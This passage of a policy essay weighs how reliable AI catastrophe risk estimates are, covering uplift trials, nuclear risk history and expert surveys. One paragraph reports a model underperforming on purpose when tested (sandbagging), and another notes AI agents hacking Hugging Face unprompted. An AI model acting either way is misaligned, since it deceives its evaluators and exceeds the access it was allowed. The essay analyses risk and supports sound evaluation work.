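The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) conclude instead, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, that governments should not base policy on such numbers. They agree that a forecaster must allow for a model being wrong. But no model can estimate its own chance of being wrong, so they think the final figure is bound to be a guess.

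Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways a forecaster might justify a probability of human extinction from AI. There are no similar past events to count. There is also no reliable theory, whereas astronomers can work out the frequency of large asteroid impacts from thousands of small ones. Forecasters can point to their record on other questions, but that record is weak evidence about how well they predict very rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. Under a standard scoring rule, it would take on the order of 100 million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better, so a habit of overstating tiny risks could go unnoticed.

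They also make the political argument that a government should not restrict people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. On this view, people who want restrictions have to justify their probabilities.

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is about extinction and losing control of AI, and it does not assess estimates of misuse. Their objection about missing precedents is weak for ransomware, which has thousands of victims a year, but stronger for an engineered epidemic, where Righetti had to compare would-be attackers with presidential assassins. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that forecasts may help companies make their own decisions, and they support forecasts of AI milestones. Their argument therefore mostly does not apply to a developer's private estimate of misuse risk, but it would count against a law that relied on one.

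Someone who refuses to use a probability still has to choose whether to act, however. *Big Bang, Low Bar* points out that when doing nothing is one of the options, decision-makers have to work with rough and contested probabilities. A government that decides against a safeguard is acting as if the chance of needing it were too low to justify the cost.

Narayanan and Kapoor propose choosing policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible. Better monitoring of infectious disease might qualify. But this offers little help with a measure that makes sense only if the risk is high, such as a ban on publishing a model's weights. They oppose restrictions on AI development and say these would probably increase the risk. One reader of the essay objected that it is hard to be confident of that if the risk is so uncertain.

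### Attackers adapt

Terrorism is harder to predict than mechanical failure. An engineer can test a thousand valves to find out how often they stick, and strengthening the pump next to a valve won't make the valve stick more often. Attackers look for whatever nobody has strengthened. They also make few attempts and keep many of them secret.

The US Department of Homeland Security faced this problem in its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, completed in 2006. Experts estimated how likely terrorists were to choose each target and pathogen, and computer models estimated the casualties. The department then ranked 28 biological agents by risk. The National Research Council's review, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), identifies serious faults, including mathematical mistakes, models far more detailed than the data could support, and basic questions about how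 to represent terrorists.

Five members of the committee made the last objection in a separate article, *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008). They complain that the department treated a terrorist's decision like an earthquake or a reactor failure. They argue that if its method had been applied to the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts would have given small probabilities to the World Trade Center as the target and planes as the weapon, and the risk would have looked insignificant even after multiplying by the number of deaths.

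This example proves less than Parnell and colleagues suggest. Any single plot should have a low probability, and a sound model adds up the probabilities of all the plots terrorists might choose.

A better reason for their objection is that fixed probabilities can make defences look more effective than they are. Suppose attackers have a 4% chance of success with one company's AI model, and safeguards would cut this to 1%. An analyst who assumes the attackers will keep using that model concludes that the safeguards prevent three-quarters of the expected damage. But if a rival's unprotected model would give the attackers a 3% chance, they can switch to it, and the safeguards prevent only a quarter of it.

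Parnell and colleagues recommend models that calculate which attack would best serve the terrorists' aims. The Department of Homeland Security disagreed in its *DHS S&T Technical Review of NRC Draft Report* (2008), saying that its experts had already taken the attackers' intelligence into account. It also objected that this approach amounted to planning for the worst case, because it assumed that terrorists always knew which choice would do the most harm. The department said that even the US government, with a decade of sophisticated modelling, could not always predict that. After the final NRC report came out, the department promised to adopt the report's credible and actionable recommendations.

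In his model, Righetti assumes a 50% chance that an attacker will pick a suitable virus if one is known. If attackers always chose correctly, the yearly chance of an epidemic would double. That is a small change compared with his 90% interval, whose upper end is 70 times its lower end.

### The 1975 reactor study

Supporters of numerical estimates can point to nuclear safety, where critics once raised many of the same objections. American regulators originally relied on engineers' judgement. Bartel (2016) explains in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* that designers had to protect a plant against a list of "credible" accidents, and aimed to make a catastrophe "incredible". In 1953, a statistician at General Electric proposed calculating the chance of disaster from the small failures that might lead to it. Within eight months the company found that it couldn't get realistic answers, partly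 because its staff had trouble imagining every path to failure.

The government tried again in 1972, which led to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually called WASH-1400. When it came out, the commission told the press that someone living near a nuclear plant had a 1 in 5 billion chance per year of being killed in a reactor accident. Ord and colleagues' formula shows how much that estimate depended on the study being sound. With a 1% chance that the study was flawed, and a 1 in 1 million yearly chance of death if it was, the overall chance would be 1 in 100 million, 50 times higher.

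A review group later said that it couldn't tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but that the stated error ranges were far too narrow. Data were often missing, and the analysts couldn't quantify common-cause failures, in which one event disables several parts at once.

In January 1979, the commission's chairman sent Congress its response (Hendrie, 1979). The commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary and said that it no longer considered the overall risk figure reliable. The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's television broadcast *Nuclear Reactors* reported that the news had given opponents of nuclear power a psychological boost.

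But the commission kept the method and supported wider use of it. Its staff could use the study to compare designs and find the most important accident sequences, as long as they took account of the criticisms. They could not base a decision mainly on the study's probabilities.

About ten weeks later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a series of minor faults and operator mistakes. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, WASH-1400 had identified key weaknesses that led to the accident, and this restored its credibility.

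### How far the comparison holds

Three Mile Island vindicated the study's account of how accidents happen, but not its estimate of the total risk. Even that success should be discounted somewhat, because a study that describes many accident sequences has a good chance of including one like the next accident, and this study's publication four years earlier had not prevented the accident. The American Nuclear Society also warns against treating the method's eventual success as inevitable, given the decades of frustration before it.

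AI analysts may also come to understand better how attacks happen, even if their overall risk estimate is wrong, but they have less to base their analysis on. A reactor has a known design and parts that engineers can test, and stays much the same for years. AI models change within months, whereas the commission took more than three years to disown its reactor risk figure.

Human behavior is difficult to model even in a nuclear power plant. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, complains that nuclear risk studies assume workers make far fewer mistakes than operating experience shows. Analysts can at least count those mistakes, but they have no comparable record of how many people would release a virus if an AI model made it possible.

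The comparison works best for cybercrime, where analysts can test many of the steps and attacks are frequent enough to reveal a bad estimate. For an engineered epidemic, the study's later success is less useful than the commission's 1979 warning to its staff that it is difficult to have much confidence in estimates "well below the values set by experience". As the earlier calculation showed, 50 years without such an epidemic can rule out only a yearly chance above about 6%, so a claim that the chance is one in a million would have to rest almost entirely on argument.

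## Whether capability tests overstate or understate the danger

Nobody can check estimates of engineered epidemics against past cases, so the estimates rely heavily on capability evaluations. Sceptics think this makes the estimates too high. Tests measure what a model knows or can do on a computer, but an attacker also needs hands-on skill, money, secrecy and persistence through months of failed experiments.

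### Many biologists, few attacks

Sceptics start by noting that biological attacks are rare. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine every year. Yet the deadliest biological attack in modern US history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. People who want to commit mass murder rarely have the training and resources to do it with a disease.

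Attackers who solve the technical problems can still fail when they carry out the attack, and test questions about laboratory work don't measure that risk of failure. In 1995, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill 14 people on the Tokyo subway. Its original plan for releasing the sarin could have killed hundreds, but its members fell back on a much cruder method.

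Attacks are rare, which is a good argument against treating a test score as a measure of risk. It is a weaker argument against Righetti's model, which already assumes that hardly anyone wants to cause an epidemic. His inputs imply that, worldwide, a biology PhD attempts to cause one only about once every 22 years, and that there is a 97% chance that these attempts cause no epidemic over 25 years.

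It also does not address the worry that AI will give the skill to people who already have the motive. Jasper Götting of SecureBio told Transformer that researchers understand the operational side of an attack less well than the laboratory side. AI models are already good at some kinds of planning, so tests that leave out operations may miss some of the danger as well as some of the obstacles.

### 153 novices in a laboratory

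The best evidence for the sceptics is a hands-on trial that Active Site ran in 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which Righetti co-authored, describes it in full. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory. The researchers gave 77 of them, chosen at random, access to the internet and the best AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet.

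The participants received only safety training. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and they had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a common laboratory virus. Together, these tasks model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

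| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Experts' and superforecasters' prediction | 27% | 12% |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| The same, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Of the measured differences in the table, only the last is statistically significant, and it excludes people who dropped out. There were other signs that AI helped a little. The AI group successfully grew cells about six days sooner, and a larger share of it reached 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked.

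Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model that they chose after the trial. They estimate that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). For the three core tasks together, the estimate is 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). Both intervals are consistent with AI making no difference or even lowering the chance of success.

### What so few successes can rule out

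With only nine successes in total, chance matters a great deal. If two more people in the AI group had finished, it would have been ahead.

The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%. Even if AI had tripled the odds, they would have missed the effect about a quarter of the time. The result would therefore probably have been "not significant" even if AI had nearly doubled the completion rate.

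Larger effects fit the data much less well. If the true rate with AI had been the 27% the forecasters predicted, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would be about one in a million. A rough calculation from the counts puts the difference between the groups at anywhere from 10 percentage points in favour of the internet to 7 points in favour of AI. Righetti's main scenario assumes a gain of 10 points for science graduates, which is just outside that range. But his graduates have three months in the laboratory, while the participants had 156 hours, or about a month of full-time work.

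A modest effect could still do a lot of harm. If AI multiplied everyone's chance of laboratory success in Righetti's model by 1.32 and changed nothing else, the yearly chance of an epidemic would rise from 0.16% to 0.21%. At 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, that is about 1,300 more expected deaths a year. Across the 95% interval around 1.32, the change ranges from about 1,200 fewer deaths a year to 5,400 more. The central estimate of 1,300 is only about 6% of the increase in his main scenario, so the trial is good evidence that AI had not brought about that scenario by mid-2025, but poor evidence that AI added no risk.

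### Why novices got less than the scores promised

AI has improved people's performance much more on digital tasks than in the laboratory. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the research, cites a study in which novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet on eight sets of digital biology tasks. This figure and the laboratory figure of 1.42 don't measure quite the same thing, but a risk model that used 4.16 to estimate laboratory uplift would have been far too high.

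The records of the laboratory trial suggest some reasons. AI models often gave participants the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and novices may not know enough to notice. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video shows what healthy cells look like and how to handle them. Over the weeks, participants with AI came to think it less useful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

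In some ways, the trial made the work easier than it would be for an attacker. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified the DNA task and let participants do the tasks separately, and nobody had to work in secret. In other ways, the trial made the work harder. Participants couldn't study between sessions and had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never gave a model a photograph of their work.

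One of the trial's organisers writes in a post for METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate what AI does outside them. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, which helps explain why there are so few others. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compares seven AI companies and lists a trial with human participants for only one, Anthropic.

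### Newer models, tested on paper

Anthropic has since run trials with people who are much closer to being able to carry out an attack. To test Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, it gave biologists with doctorates but no weapons experience 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders looked for 18 critical failures, any of which would make the procedure fail.

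| Help available | Participants | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Anthropic's mark for a notable result | | Below 1.8 |

The biologists with Mythos Preview did significantly better than a group of six who had only the internet. But even the best protocol had two critical failures, and Anthropic warns that there would still be a large gap between writing a perfect protocol and carrying it out in a laboratory. People did worse with Opus 4.6 than with the older Opus 4.5, but the groups were small and their conditions differed slightly, so this may mean very little.

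A test score alone might overstate how much a model would help an attacker. Mythos Preview scored 57% on an automated virology test with images, while experts average 22%. But when ten biologists used the model to plan a catastrophic biological attack, graders found no plan that was both much improved by the model and likely to work.

Anthropic's September 2026 tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 give the sceptics less support. Anthropic paired each of five biologists with an expert in using language models and asked them to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease. Their teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell their plans from the others. Seven of the nine participants who rated the task thought it would have been impossible without the model. Nobody can calculate uplift from the exercise, because there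 were only five teams and all of them used AI. It does suggest that a biologist gets much more out of a model when working with a skilled user, which the novices in the laboratory trial did not have.

The one recent trial from another company adds little evidence. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, published by the AI company Reflection in November 2026, describes a small trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a virus. The trial compared Reflection's model, Beam, with a rival, Kimi K3, and found no statistically significant difference, which is also what it would find if both models were equally dangerous. Reflection says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models. No one appears to have published results from a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models.

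### An attack on the power grid

Sceptics can make a similar argument about cyberattacks, which need no laboratory but may need a great deal of organisation. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* estimates that to do $100 billion of damage, attackers would have to cut off power to around 100 million people for roughly a week. That is about 10,000 times the disruption caused by any grid cyberattack on record.

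The study looks at two ways to do this. Attackers could damage essential equipment, or they could start a blackout that spreads and then keep the power off. The study finds no single technical bottleneck in either. The main constraint seems to be the ability to coordinate many different skills in attacks on dozens or even hundreds of targets. For a computer worm, by contrast, Halstead and Righetti identified one scarce skill that a model might supply. A high score for finding software flaws is therefore a better warning of a worm than of a week-long national blackout.

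GovAI concludes that developers shouldn't adopt costly safeguards specifically to prevent grid attacks that do $100 billion of damage. An AI model that let less skilled attackers do this much damage would probably create worse dangers elsewhere first. Leading states may already be able to cause it, but outside a war they have strong reasons to fear retaliation. Attacks that do $10 billion of damage look easier, and may be a more useful basis for capability thresholds.

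Coordination is a strong defence only while each part of the attack is unreliable. Suppose attackers need 50 independent intrusions to succeed together.

| Chance that each intrusion succeeds | Chance that all 50 succeed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 8% |
| 99% | 61% |

Real attackers could succeed without hitting every target, and a mistake at one target might alert the others. Still, in this example, a seemingly small improvement from 90% to 99% on a test of single intrusions makes the full attack more than 100 times as likely to succeed. A developer that tested only single intrusions would overstate the danger at 90% and could badly understate how much it increases at 99%.

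### A lower bound on ability

The opposite view is that tests understate the danger, because a test result is only a lower bound on a model's ability. An attacker may find a better method than the testers did, or build better software around the model.

There is good evidence that a model's results depend on how people use it. In the digital study, the AI models did better alone than novices did using them. When Anthropic let Mythos Preview write the virus protocol by itself, with extra tools, every attempt at least matched that of the median biologist using the model. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in 2025 that models with tools such as search and code execution could automate more of the work around dangerous experiments, including designing feasible protocols. Tests without those tools might have missed this ability.

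Even so, a test score can overstate a model's ability. The model may have seen the answers in training, as OpenAI suspected with some of the software flaws it used to test Astra. Graders can also be too generous. In a test of designing DNA that escapes screening, Anthropic found that the automatic scoring might pass designs that would not produce a working virus and reject others that might be valid. The company plans to drop the test. Developers' worst-case testing, which gives a model many attempts and removes its refusals, also reduces how much scores understate its ability.

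Even if a capability test understates what an AI model can do, its result can overstate the risk of an attack. Suppose testers find that a model gives science graduates an 11% chance of succeeding in the laboratory, but a better method would have given them 20%. In Righetti's model, only 26% of those graduates would overcome the practical obstacles, so the chance of a successful attack would be about 5%. An analyst who read the 11% as the chance of a successful attack would still put it about twice too high. Sceptics can therefore be right about what an attacker will manage even if their critics are right about what the model can do.

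A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo Research, for example, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes underperformed on purpose. Anthropic saw its Mythos 5.1 occasionally refuse or underperform on dangerous biology tasks, even in the version without safeguards, but judged that this did not significantly affect its conclusions. For misuse, deliberate underperformance hides a danger only if the model would help a real attacker more than it helped the testers. A model that avoided dangerous biology whoever was asking would be less useful to both, unless the attacker retrained it.

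### Results that go out of date

Test results can also become outdated soon after testers record them. Companies released four new frontier models during the laboratory trial, according to METR, and the tested models were no longer the best by the time the researchers published their results. METR recommends running such trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests that companies run on each model. That would leave a gap of some months, which METR considers tolerable when a company can still tighten its safeguards, but not when a release is irreversible.

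In cybersecurity, findings have gone out of date quickly. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* stated that AI systems were automating more parts of cyberattacks but could not yet carry them out autonomously. In July, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. Forecasters had already underestimated how fast AI would progress in both fields.

Models have improved less evenly in biology. Mythos Preview scored 57% on the virology test with images, and the later Mythos 5.1 scored 58%. Biology experts who tried both Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 rated the newer model no higher. Yet Anthropic has become less confident in its models' safety. ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the company said its 2025 models, such as Claude Opus 4, were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research,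 but that it could no longer give the same assurance about its current models.

Novices in the laboratory trial used those 2025 models, among others. Anthropic considered those models well below the threshold for skilled users, so the trial's null result can't show what skilled users could do with current models.

### What recorded misuse adds

Records of real misuse avoid the problem of artificial tests, but they include only what someone noticed and chose to publish. In September 2026, Anthropic described cases it had found since December 2025. According to ABC News, the users included spyware vendors and state-sponsored groups spreading propaganda. In one biology case, Anthropic's systems blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research aimed to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and escape immunity, though the company acknowledged that such research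 could also lead to better vaccines.

That case shows that people ask for help with potentially dangerous research, but not that this applicant meant harm or that the model would have made the research succeed. Anthropic said it had chosen the most notable and novel cases, so we can't tell from them how common misuse is. Apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities, none of the cases involved Anthropic's most powerful models.

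The evidence from cybercrime is stronger, but it has a similar gap. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds strong evidence that criminals and state-sponsored groups use AI in their operations. It remains uncertain whether AI has made cyberattacks more numerous or more severe, because it is hard to know what the same attackers would have done without it. The Hugging Face attack is some evidence of what AI agents can do, but it wasn't misuse, because no human attacker directed it.

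Even a good record of small incidents is weak evidence about the risk of catastrophe. Suppose investigators examined 100 AI-assisted attacks from one year and found that none was catastrophic. They could be 95% confident only that fewer than 3% of such attacks are catastrophic, and a 3% rate would still mean three catastrophes a year. To show that the risk is much lower, they would need a much longer record, or evidence about how small attacks turn into large ones.

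The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, notes that developers and government institutes now treat a major AI-enabled terrorist attack as a credible concern, which is a judgement about what could happen rather than a count of past attacks. The paper makes nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such attack may occur. If one takes place, people could use these predictions to check the paper's account of the danger.

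### Different errors in biology and cyber

For novices in biology, the evidence supports the sceptics' view that estimates of laboratory uplift based on written or automated tests have probably been too high. The trial of 153 people gives a better starting point than those tests. An analyst should widen the interval to allow for newer models and more skilled users of AI, but has no good reason yet to raise the uplift estimate from 1.3 or 1.4 to 4.

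The trial is much less informative about trained biologists, yet biology PhDs account for about three-quarters of the baseline risk in Righetti's model. If AI doubled their chance of laboratory success and helped nobody else, the yearly chance of an epidemic would rise by 0.12 percentage points, or about 3,000 expected deaths a year. That is more than twice the 1,300 from the earlier calculation, in which AI gave everyone the trial's modest uplift. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Anthropic's paper trials suggest that even people with doctorates make fatal mistakes with a model's help. Without a laboratory trial of such people, it is unknown whether capability tests overstate or understate the danger from them.

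In cybersecurity, the evidence better supports the view that tests understate the danger, at least for technical ability. Testers can measure that ability more directly than in biology, as they did with Astra, and it has grown faster than experts expected, so an estimate based on last year's tests will probably be too low. This applies most clearly to worms and other attacks that depend on one scarce technical skill. For a $100 billion attack on the power grid, a test of technical skill alone would still overstate the danger, because attackers would also need the people and organisation to hit so many targets together.

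## How much expected harm lies in the rarest events, and who can judge it

Capability tests can help an analyst estimate whether an attack would succeed, but not how many people it would kill. For an engineered virus, analysts usually base their estimate of the death toll on natural epidemics, and the average toll of those epidemics depends heavily on a few very large ones.

### A few epidemics set the average

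A distribution is heavy-tailed if rare, very large outcomes account for much of the average. Wealth is heavy-tailed. Adding one person with $100 billion to a stadium of 50,000 people would raise their average wealth by about $2 million. Height is not heavy-tailed, and adding the tallest person alive would barely change the crowd's average height.

Epidemic deaths are like wealth in that a few extreme cases account for much of the total. To choose the average death toll for his bioterrorism model, Righetti compared several sources. One study looked at epidemics since 1600, and another adjusted its results, partly by using only modern data. A third covered the influenza pandemics of the 20th century and gave a much higher average, about 20 million deaths. Without that third study, most of the averages fell between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths per epidemic. When he also left out epidemics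 that kill more than 100 million people, the averages dropped to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million.

A simple formula reproduces this drop. The study of epidemics since 1600 found that their sizes follow a Pareto distribution, in which

*chance that an epidemic kills more than x people = (m ÷ x)^α*

where *m* is the smallest epidemic that counts and *α*, the exponent, sets how quickly large epidemics become rare. Take a minimum of 10,000 deaths and an exponent of 0.5. One epidemic in ten then kills more than a million people, and one in a hundred kills more than 100 million. The table also assumes that no epidemic can kill more than a billion.

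| Deaths in the epidemic | Share of epidemics | Share of all deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 69% | 0.7% |
| 100,000 to 1 million | 22% | 2% |
| 1 million to 10 million | 7% | 7% |
| 10 million to 100 million | 2% | 22% |
| 100 million to 1 billion | 0.7% | 69% |

Each row's epidemics are ten times as deadly as those in the row above and about a third as common, so they cause about three times as many deaths in total. The typical epidemic kills about 40,000 people, while the average is 3.2 million. If the largest possible epidemic killed 100 million people instead of a billion, the average would be 1.0 million. Epidemics that kill more than 100 million people therefore cause about two-thirds of the expected deaths, though they are fewer than 1% of all epidemics.

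Historical records are a poor guide to events this rare. If this curve were exactly right, a list of 100 past epidemics would have an even chance of including none that killed more than 100 million people. An analyst who calculated the mean death toll from a list without such an epidemic would, on average, get about 1.0 million, less than a third of the true mean, and could not detect the error from the list alone.

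### When the upper limit is a guess

With an exponent of 0.5, the average death toll is the square root of the product of the smallest and largest tolls. The average therefore depends heavily on the largest toll, which nobody knows. The last column of the table shows each average multiplied by Righetti's baseline, a 0.15% yearly chance of an engineered epidemic.

| Largest possible epidemic | Average deaths per epidemic | Expected deaths per year |
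|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1.0 million | 1,500 |
| 1 billion | 3.2 million | 4,700 |
| 8 billion, roughly everyone | 8.9 million | 13,000 |
| No limit | Infinite | Infinite |

Raising the maximum death toll from 100 million to 8 billion multiplies expected deaths by about nine. In Righetti's main scenario, AI multiplies the yearly chance of an epidemic by about seven. A guess about how many people the worst possible virus could kill can therefore change the estimate more than all the model's assumptions about AI.

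Even when an analyst is fairly confident of a low limit, a small chance of a much higher one can greatly affect the estimate. An analyst who is 90% sure that the limit is 100 million deaths, and thinks there is a 10% chance that it is 8 billion, should use an average of 1.8 million deaths. Half of that average comes from the higher limit. Giving severe harms extra weight makes the result even more sensitive to the limit. If the analyst squares the number of deaths, raising the limit from 100 million to a billion multiplies the weighted harm by 32, compared with 3.2 without squaring.

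The exponent is uncertain too. With a limit of a billion deaths, the average is 6.7 million deaths if the exponent is 0.4 and 1.5 million if it is 0.6. Even with a perfect record of 50 epidemics, researchers could not reliably distinguish between those two exponents.

Two analysts can also agree on the average number of deaths and disagree about how much of it comes from the largest epidemics. Righetti uses an average of 2.5 million deaths, not far from the 3.2 million in the first table. But the upper end of his 90% interval is only 10 million, about half the number of people he says died because of COVID-19. If his distribution is roughly lognormal, preventing every epidemic that would kill more than 100 million people would remove only about 3% of the expected deaths, compared with 69% in the Pareto example.

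Natural epidemics may not be the right guide to attacks. An attacker may choose the virus that is easiest to make instead of the deadliest. But an attacker is trying to kill people, which makes the smallest death tolls less likely. The forecasters in the survey Righetti used, especially the subject experts, thought human-caused epidemics with more than 100 million deaths were far less likely than the historical curve implies. Righetti suggests that a virus capable of killing that many people may be much harder to design on purpose.

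The economist Martin Weitzman published a related result about climate change in 2009, known as the dismal theorem. Limited data leave scientists unsure how widely the possible outcomes are spread, and he showed that this uncertainty produces a heavy tail. He also assumed, as economists commonly do, that a further loss hurts more the less people have left, without any upper limit. The harm then grows faster than its probability shrinks, so the expected loss is infinite unless the analyst limits how bad the worst outcome can be. The answer depends on the limit the analyst chooses.

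Another economist, William Nordhaus, replied that the theorem holds only under special conditions, including a very heavy tail and an extreme aversion to the worst losses. An infinite expected loss is also useless for making decisions, because it would justify paying any price for any measure that slightly reduced the risk. Deaths from an engineered virus can't be infinite, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them. But the expected number of deaths still depends on an upper limit that the data don't supply, and an analyst who reports that number without the limit leaves out one of its most important inputs.

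### Three surveys of experts

When records run out, analysts often ask experts. Three recent surveys asked about AI catastrophes, with very different designs.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs LEAP, a standing panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and elsewhere who make forecasts every month (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The panel's ninth wave, in May and June 2026, covered major risks. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) compares the experts' answers with those of superforecasters and the public.

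*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study with 272 AI experts from 37 countries. Over three rounds, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm for each risk they knew about.

The third survey, *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), comes from a think tank, the Institute for Security and Technology. Its respondents were 111 American national security practitioners, 87% of whom had worked for the US government.

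| | LEAP | Delphi study | Practitioner survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | May–June 2026 | September–November 2025 | April–July 2026 |
| What counts as a catastrophe | More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | More than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm | More than 10 million deaths |
| Cause | AI, by any route | Use of AI for weapons or cyberattacks | AI, by any route |
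| Deadline | 2050 | 2030 | 2050 |
| Result | Median expert: 1% if AI progress is slow, 5% if it is rapid | Average: 21% | 26% of respondents gave 10% or more; most gave less |

The Delphi study's 21% and LEAP's 1% are probabilities of different events. The Delphi study's figure is for events that kill at least a million people, while LEAP's is for events that kill 10% of humanity, or about 800 million people. On the Pareto curve with an exponent of 0.5, events 800 times as large are 28 times as rare, which would reduce the Delphi study's 21% to about 0.7%. For 2030, the Delphi study's deadline, the median LEAP expert gave 0.08% with slow AI progress and 1% with rapid progress. The 0.7% falls between these figures, so the two surveys may not disagree.

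That conversion is only a rough guide, because nobody knows whether AI disasters would follow the same curve as epidemics. It also treats the 21% as a chance of mass death, although the Delphi study also counted purely financial losses, and the scale MIT FutureTech published for it includes "authoritarian lock-in". Comparing the surveys properly would require knowing the shape of the tail, which the surveys were supposed to help estimate.

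The wording of the scale also affected the Delphi results. "Severe" financial harm ended at $10 billion and "catastrophic" harm began at $100 billion, so a $50 billion cyberattack fit neither category. Saeri and colleagues had raised the catastrophic minimum from $10 billion after a pilot test, because some AI risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. They warn that small changes to the scale could move some risks above or below a 10% chance of catastrophe.

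### What the answers imply about the tail

LEAP also asked about a smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert put the chance of this by 2050 at 62%, and the median superforecaster at 70%. The larger catastrophe requires about 16 million times as many deaths as the minimum of 50. On the epidemic curve, that would make it 4,000 times less likely than the smaller disaster, but the experts thought it only 12 to 62 times less likely.

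The experts may have good reasons for this. An AI system that escaped human control might do damage with no natural stopping point, and LEAP's question covers that possibility as well as misuse. Some forecasters disagreed, arguing that smaller disasters would lead governments to act before anything so large could happen. But the gap may also be small because people find it hard to tell a 1% chance from a 0.01% chance. Righetti makes a similar point about rare attacks, where no data can help people choose between once in 100 years and once in 10,000.

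The difference has a large effect on expected harm. A 1% chance of at least 800 million deaths by 2050 comes to about 330,000 expected deaths a year, and a 5% chance comes to 1.6 million. Righetti's main scenario, with a 1.0% yearly chance of an epidemic that kills 2.5 million people on average, gives 25,000 a year. LEAP covers many more causes, so these figures don't contradict each other. But if someone added them together, almost all of the total would come from the experts' answer about the most extreme event.

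Averaging hides disagreement about such events. Saeri and colleagues found that their experts mostly agreed about moderate harm and disagreed most about the probability of catastrophic harm. The 95% interval around the 21% average, from 15% to 27.5%, measures only how precisely they know this panel's average. The experts' individual estimates varied more widely, and the interval is not a range likely to contain the true risk.

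A median can conceal high estimates from a minority, even when those estimates add substantially to the expected harm. If 26% of the practitioners gave at least a 10% chance to a catastrophe with more than 10 million deaths, the average answer must be at least 2.6%, even if everyone else said zero. That average implies more than 10,000 expected deaths a year between now and 2050. Many of the practitioners were reluctant to give numbers, and only 56 of the 111 gave concrete answers both to this question and to one about how much catastrophic risk society should accept.

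The respondents are not a random sample either. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recruited respondents through professional networks and warn that people worried about AI may be overrepresented. Some of the Delphi experts nominated themselves, and they rated only risks in their own fields, where they may be especially concerned. Saeri and colleagues add that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. The research teams also overlap. Bridget Williams of the Forecasting Research Institute helped write the practitioner survey, and Tkeshelashvili is among the Delphi study's many authors, so agreement between the surveys is weaker evidence than it would be if the teams were independent.

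LEAP did ask for one set of forecasts that can soon be checked. In 2025, Americans reported to the FBI nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime. For 2026, the median expert predicted $25 billion if AI progress through 2030 is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. For 2031, the predictions were $46 billion and $70 billion, with a one in four chance of at least $93 billion if progress is rapid. Accurate forecasts would show that the experts understand ordinary cybercrime, but they would be much weaker evidence that the experts can judge the risk of a catastrophe with 800 million deaths.

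### A forecast that has run its course

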